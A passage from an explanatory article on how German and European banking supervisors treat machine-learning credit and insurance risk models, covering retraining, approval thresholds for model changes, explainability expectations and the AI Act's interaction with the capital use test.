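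Respondents also asked supervisors to define model change more precisely and to approve models faster, so that banks and insurers would not be at a competitive disadvantage. The committee argued that data now change much more quickly. The two requests are connected because a broad definition of change does less harm if approval takes weeks than if it takes a year or more. The ECB has since moved closer to the industry's position on approval speed with its reform of October 2026.

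Frequent retraining may not become common in models that set capital. Insurers in particular did not expect to retrain machine learning risk models more often than traditional ones, and the committee saw no greater need to do so either. Insurers did see a possible need in areas such as fraud detection. One reason may be that fraudsters can change their methods within days, while a bank has to wait up to a year to see whether a borrower defaults. But even annual retraining can eventually carry a model far from its approved version.

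### An illustration with four retrainings

Suppose a bank has a model that assigns each of its 100 borrowers to a rating grade, and supervisors require approval for any change that moves more than 10 borrowers to a different grade. The bank retrains the model four times, and each retraining moves 4 borrowers. No single retraining needs approval, but after the fourth, up to 16 borrowers can have a different grade from the one the approved model would give them. The number is lower if some borrowers move more than once.

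The effect on capital can be considerable. Suppose each borrower has a €1 million loan with a risk weight of 100 percent, so the bank needs €8 million of capital at 8 percent. If every move halves the borrower's risk weight, each retraining lowers the capital requirement by €160,000, or 2 percent of the original amount. The four retrainings together lower it by €640,000, or 8 percent.

| What counts as a model change | Result after four retrainings | What the rule catches | What it misses |
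|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 borrowers differ from the previous version | No approval needed | One large step | Any number of small steps |
| More than 10 borrowers differ from the approved version | Approval needed at the third retraining, if 12 borrowers differ | Small steps that add up | Changes in the model that leave these grades alone |
| The network's structure changes | Approval needed only if a retraining alters the structure | A new structure, even if few grades change | Small steps within the same structure |
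| The bank adds risk factors | No approval needed if the inputs stay the same | New inputs | New uses of the old inputs |
| Anything except training and tuning | No approval needed | A switch to a new method | All effects of retraining, even if 40 borrowers move at once |
| The learning process changes | No approval needed if the process stays the same | A new process, even if only one borrower moves | Small steps under the same process |

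The table omits the demand that banks explain jumps in the results, because that demand does not determine when a model needs approval. It probably would not apply here either, since moving 4 borrowers in 100 is a small change.

The committee's second condition, constant monitoring, could reveal a problem that its rule on the learning process misses, but perhaps too late. If the bank retrains the model every quarter, it must wait a year to compare the first retrained version's PDs with actual defaults. By then it has retrained the model four times. Late payments may give an earlier warning, but they are not the defaults that the model predicts.

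The comparison with the approved version is the only one of these rules that reliably detects the accumulated moves. The bank would have to keep that version and run it on the same borrowers and data as the current one. Otherwise, if a company lost half its revenue and deserved a worse grade, the downgrade would look like an effect of retraining. The comparison could also be added to the committee's proposal. Supervisors would approve the learning process once, and the bank could retrain freely until too many grades differed from those of the approved version. Exceeding the limit would give supervisors a reason to examine the new model, but it would not prove that the model was worse, since the approved one might be out of date.

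## How the EBA and the ECB answered the same questions

In November 2021, four months after the German consultation paper, the EBA (2021) advised banks to compare a model with its last approved version whenever they update it. The EBA dropped this advice in 2023, but the ECB asked for something similar in 2025. The two European authorities agreed with BaFin and the Bundesbank on most other points, but they tied their answers to particular articles of EU law and told banks more precisely what to do.

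### Which authority is responsible for which firm

The EBA drafts detailed rules for banks across the EU but does not supervise individual banks. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, generally those with more than €30 billion in assets, and its guide to internal models is for them. BaFin and the Bundesbank supervise Germany's smaller banks and help the ECB supervise the larger ones. The ECB's guide therefore matters more than the German papers to a large German bank that wants to use a neural network in its IRB model.

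Neither the EBA's papers nor the ECB's guide covers insurers. BaFin supervises German insurers, and their internal models fall under Solvency II, the EU's supervisory law for insurance. BaFin's 2023 MaRisk requirements for models don't apply to insurers either, since MaRisk is for banks.

### What the EBA recommended

The EBA's 2021 discussion paper dealt only with IRB models. Unlike BaFin and the Bundesbank, the EBA adopted a working definition of machine learning as models with many parameters that need large amounts of data and can capture non-linear relationships. It conceded that the boundary is not sharp, because even a linear regression becomes more complex as the modeller adds squares and higher powers of the inputs.

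A single setting can also make a simple method complex. A decision tree sorts borrowers through a series of yes-or-no tests. With two tests per borrower, it can use up to three variables and produce four different estimates. With ten, it can use up to 1,023 variables and produce 1,024 estimates.

The EBA then went through the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), the EU law that sets banks' capital requirements, and identified the articles that machine learning makes harder to satisfy. These are some of them:

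| CRR article | What the bank must do | Why machine learning makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| 171 | Define clear criteria for assigning borrowers to grades | The economic link between input and output may be unclear |
| 172 and 174 | Complement the model with human judgement | Staff may not know what the model has already taken into account |
| 175 | Document the model's theory and assumptions | A complex model is hard to outline clearly |
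| 179 | Produce plausible and intuitive estimates | Results can be unintuitive, and the reasons hard to find |
| 180 | Base PDs on at least five years of data | New kinds of data may not go back that far |
| 189 | Ensure that management understands the rating system | Managers need a simple account of a complicated model |

The EBA did not conclude that any of these articles rules out machine learning. It mainly recommended that banks avoid complexity that does not significantly improve prediction. It said they should leave out inputs that add little information, and should not use unstructured data if conventional data predict about as well. Neither this recommendation nor the German demand for a good reason to choose an opaque model specifies how large the improvement must be.

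The EBA also wanted banks to analyse each risk driver, meaning each input that affects the rating, both statistically and economically. The statistical analysis shows how the result changes when only that driver changes, and how much weight the driver has overall. In the economic analysis, the bank judges whether the relationship between the driver and the result makes sense. For instance, if frequent overdrafts raise a company's PD, the explanation may be that the company is short of cash. Developers and validators should have enough training to make these judgements, and management should receive documentation that names the main drivers.

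In its 2023 follow-up report, the EBA wrote that the industry generally agreed with these recommendations. It advised caution about its conclusions because respondents had little experience with machine learning in IRB models.

### Where banks use machine learning

An IRB model usually produces a PD in two steps. In the first, which the EBA calls risk differentiation, the bank ranks its borrowers and sorts them into grades. In the second, called risk quantification, it assigns a PD to each grade, based on the average share of borrowers in that grade who defaulted each year over a long period.

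The EBA's respondents used machine learning, or planned to use it, mainly for the first step. One suggested that this was because a bank can rank borrowers with a few years of data but needs a longer history to calculate average default rates. A machine learning model therefore does not have to estimate the PD itself. If it puts a company in grade 5, the company gets that grade's long-run default rate.

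This limits the effect of an opaque model on capital, but a faulty ranking can still distort the PDs. The ECB (2026) warns about the common practice of using the same data for both steps. Suppose an overfitted model has used accidental features of the defaulters in its training data to move most of them out of the best grade. Only 2 of the 1,000 borrowers left there defaulted, so the bank gives the grade a PD of 0.2 percent. Those features do not help the model identify future defaulters, and 10 of the next 1,000 borrowers in the grade default, five times as many as the PD implied. The ECB expects banks to assess this bias and deal with it. One way is to calculate the PDs from borrowers who were not in the training data.

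In 2021 the EBA found that banks used machine learning only to complement the models that determine capital. They used it to build challenger models, clean data and select variables. In some cases a module that analysed text could raise or lower the grade that a traditional model had assigned to a borrower. The EBA also cited surveys by the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, showing that banks had turned away from machine learning in regulated areas between 2018 and 2019. It suggested that they expected supervisors to reject the models. If so, low use resulted partly from uncertainty about the rules, which makes it weaker evidence of whether the methods work.

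According to the EBA, most banks in 2023 still used regression to determine capital for credit risk, and only a few used decision trees, random forests (which combine many trees) or other machine learning methods. Banks may have used machine learning more to value collateral, the property that secures a loan. Few respondents mentioned this use, but supervisors in several countries believed it was more common than the answers indicated.

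The ECB later added a section on machine learning to its guide because the industry had asked for clarification. The request suggests continued interest but does not show how many approved models use these methods.

### No general exemption for retraining

The EBA said in both papers that credit risk, unlike market risk, does not normally change quickly. A model's parameters should therefore be generally stable, and a bank that updates its model often should analyse why it needs to. A break in economic conditions could be a good reason.

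The advice to compare each update with the last approved model appears only in the 2021 paper. In 2023 the EBA referred banks instead to Delegated Regulation 529/2014, which determines which changes to a credit risk model need approval. The EBA said it had refined the recommendation in response to feedback but did not explain why it had dropped the comparison.

In 2023 the EBA answered that a bank must assess every update of a rating system used to calculate capital requirements under this regulation. An update is material and needs approval if it significantly changes the model's ranking of borrowers or the distribution of exposures (loans and other claims) across grades. A bank may not split a material change into smaller ones. Challenger models can retrain themselves freely as long as the official rating system stays the same.

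This effectively rejects the Banking Industry Committee's proposal that only a change to the learning process should count. A retrained model that ranks borrowers very differently needs approval even if the process stays the same. This also rules out the exemption for all training that some respondents wanted.

The regulation's preamble excludes the "on-going alignment" of an approved model to its data, for the same reason that the ECB exempts maintenance of counterparty risk models. In its March 2026 draft amendment to the regulation, the EBA rejected the reading that retraining by an approved method is therefore not a change. Under the draft, a bank changes a model when it recalibrates it, even if new data are the only reason, but not when it enters a company's latest accounts into the existing model and the company's PD rises.

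The draft would replace the regulation's list of changes to IRB models, but it takes effect only once the European Commission has adopted it. It keeps the three existing categories:

| What the bank must do | Examples under the draft |
|---|---|
| Obtain approval | A switch from a simple linear model to a neural network; a fundamental change in the ranking of borrowers; a fall of at least 15 percent in the rating system's risk-weighted exposures |
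| Notify supervisors at least two months in advance | A fall of at least 5 percent in those exposures; re-estimation on new data that goes beyond adding the latest observations once a year |
| Notify supervisors afterwards, at least once a year | All other changes to the rating system |

A change would also need approval if it lowered the risk-weighted credit exposures of the whole bank by at least 1.5 percent.

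The two-month rule matters most for highly adaptive models. A bank that retrains its model every quarter would apparently have to announce each new version in advance, and a bank whose model adjusts itself every week could not meet the deadline. The draft is less clear about annual retraining. The EBA lists changes to the weights of rating criteria among those that need advance notice, and retraining nearly always changes some weights. But if this covered annual retraining, the separate rule for re-estimation more than once a year would be largely pointless, so the EBA probably meant to let banks report a routine annual update afterwards.

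The EBA's approach leads to a different result from the one the German authorities suggested for their example of a neural network that gains or loses layers. The EBA distinguishes simple linear models, simple non-linear models and more complex ones such as random forests and neural networks. A switch from one type to another needs approval. A network with an extra layer is still a complex model, so adding one would not usually need approval unless it fundamentally changed the ranking of borrowers or their spread across grades, or lowered the risk-weighted exposures enough.

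The bank decides how to measure a fundamental change in the ranking and where to set the limit. It has an interest in setting the limit high, though it would have to report the effect on the ranking to supervisors when it notifies them of a change. The percentage thresholds are fixed but apply only to decreases in risk-weighted exposures, so a retrained model that ranks borrowers much worse but leaves the total unchanged would not trigger them. The EBA recognised that a change in the ranking may affect capital only later in the business cycle, so it kept the criteria that do not depend on the amount of capital. Had it relied on the percentages alone, about 70 percent of the changes that needed approval over the previous three years would not have needed it.

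The EBA nevertheless aimed overall to reduce the number of approvals. So many changes had required approval that supervisors were overburdened and banks had to wait to use improvements. Respondents to the German consultation had also complained about such delays.

Small updates can still add up. In the earlier illustration, each of the four retrainings lowered required capital by 2 percent, which is below every threshold for the rating system. Together they lowered it by 8 percent, which would require advance notice but not approval. The draft's rule on assessing similar modifications together may not cover such retrainings, because the EBA's example is a single planned change in which a bank applies a new method first to some types of collateral and then to others.

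The ECB dealt with this problem more directly. Its guide calls models that update themselves "dynamic", and the ECB expects a bank to justify using one and to monitor how the updates affect the results. The monitoring should show when a series of small automatic changes has added up to a material one. A bank can hardly establish that without comparing the current version with an earlier fixed one, most obviously the approved version, so the ECB in effect brought back the advice that the EBA had dropped.

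The bank must also ensure that no model change requiring approval or advance notice takes effect automatically. In practice, a model could keep learning in the background while the bank calculated its capital with a fixed version that it replaced periodically.

### What the ECB expects

The ECB (2025) published its revised guide on 28 July 2025. The current version, from June 2026, is the same except that the ECB removed everything about estimating how much of an unused credit line a borrower will draw.

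The ECB's position on the definition of machine learning is between those of the German authorities and the EBA. It agrees with BaFin and the Bundesbank that there is no uniform definition and that the boundary with traditional methods is blurred. It then describes machine learning much as the EBA does, adds limited explainability as a feature, and excludes linear and logistic regression. For the techniques that count as machine learning, a bank should apply the guide in proportion to the model's complexity, which depends on the mathematical method, the data and the role of machine learning in the model. These three factors are also in the German list of characteristics.

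The ECB now expects more of banks that use machine learning, although the industry had wanted supervisors to treat every method alike. Other things being equal, a model that uses machine learning is more likely to count as material, which brings stricter internal validation and more reporting to management. Highly complex or dynamic models should typically get a thorough internal audit each year. A bank that expects only a small gain in accuracy may decide the extra work is not worth it.

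The ECB also expects a bank to justify a model's complexity. The bank can cite better predictive performance, which is all the EBA considers, but also more efficient decisions and better control of its risks.

On explainability, the ECB starts from the CRR's requirement that estimates be plausible and intuitive. If the relationship between a model's inputs and outputs is not straightforward, the bank should use explanation techniques to support its claim that the estimates meet this requirement. The techniques should show how much each risk driver contributes across all predictions and how the main drivers contribute to any single prediction. Respondents to the German consultation had thought it too early for supervisory standards on explainable AI. The ECB does not prescribe particular techniques but expects the explanations to be robust, accurate and "actionable", so that a credit officer,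 for example, could use them to decide whether to override a rating.

The ECB does not define "robust". A bank whose importance rankings were as unstable as those in Lin and Wang's credit card study might struggle to satisfy the ECB on the middle-ranked inputs. Validators should review the explanation techniques at least once a year, and the bank must document the techniques' weaknesses.

The ECB also looks at how staff use the model. It would treat a large number of overrides as a strong sign of a possible problem with the model's design, particularly its complexity. The number of overrides tests explainability in practice, because credit officers who keep replacing the model's ratings either do not understand them or have good reason to disagree. A low number is weaker evidence, because staff may accept ratings they do not understand.

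The Banking Industry Committee had argued that a bank can make training reproducible by fixing its random numbers. The ECB now expects banks to store the starting values that generate these numbers. In some cases it also expects them to store the order of the training data, because some methods learn from one small group of borrowers at a time and give a different result if the order changes.

### The AI Act and the duty to use the same ratings

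Banks that lend to individuals also have to consider the EU's AI Act, which places special duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 listed assessing individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The German consultation raised the question of contradictions between the proposal and banking supervision, and Wuermeling of the Bundesbank objected to double regulation.

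The two sets of rules overlap because of the use test. Under the CRR, the ratings a bank uses to calculate its capital requirements must also play an essential role in its lending decisions and risk management. The test is meant to stop banks from using a model only to lower those requirements.

Suppose a bank removes postcodes from its model for consumer loans because using them puts an ethnic minority at a disadvantage. If the bank also uses the model's ratings to calculate capital, its PDs and required capital change too, although the AI Act is not about capital.

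In 2021 the EBA thought that banks should take the AI Act's requirements into account in IRB models where relevant. In 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the Act, the EBA argued that the high-risk category should cover only the decision to grant credit to individuals. The Act would then affect IRB models only indirectly, through the use test. The EBA's preliminary comparison suggested that most of the Act's requirements were consistent with banking law, or that a bank would meet them by complying with financial rules. Others were procedural, such as keeping technical documents for ten years. Only the requirements on bias testing and human oversight might affect how a model performs.

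The EBA also argued that a well-functioning and well-governed model that distinguishes between people by their credit risk does not in itself violate their fundamental rights. However, a model can predict defaults accurately and still rely on an input that is mostly a proxy for ethnic origin. The EBA acknowledged that banking rules are not designed to prevent unlawful discrimination, so a bank cannot rule out discrimination just by following them. It expected banks to review non-financial inputs and consider whether financial ones would predict defaults equally well.

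The final Act, adopted in 2024, largely follows the EBA's distinction. Under Recital 58, AI systems that EU law provides for calculating the capital requirements of banks and insurers should not count as high-risk. This answers the objection to double regulation for the capital calculation itself, but the use test remains. The ECB still notes in its 2026 guide that the Act could affect Pillar 1 models through that test.

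The problem mostly doesn't affect models for lending to companies, because the high-risk category concerns individuals. For consumer loans, a bank could try to avoid it by using machine learning to calculate capital requirements and a simpler model for lending decisions. The ECB would expect the bank to explain why the model it uses for capital isn't good enough to help decide who gets a loan.
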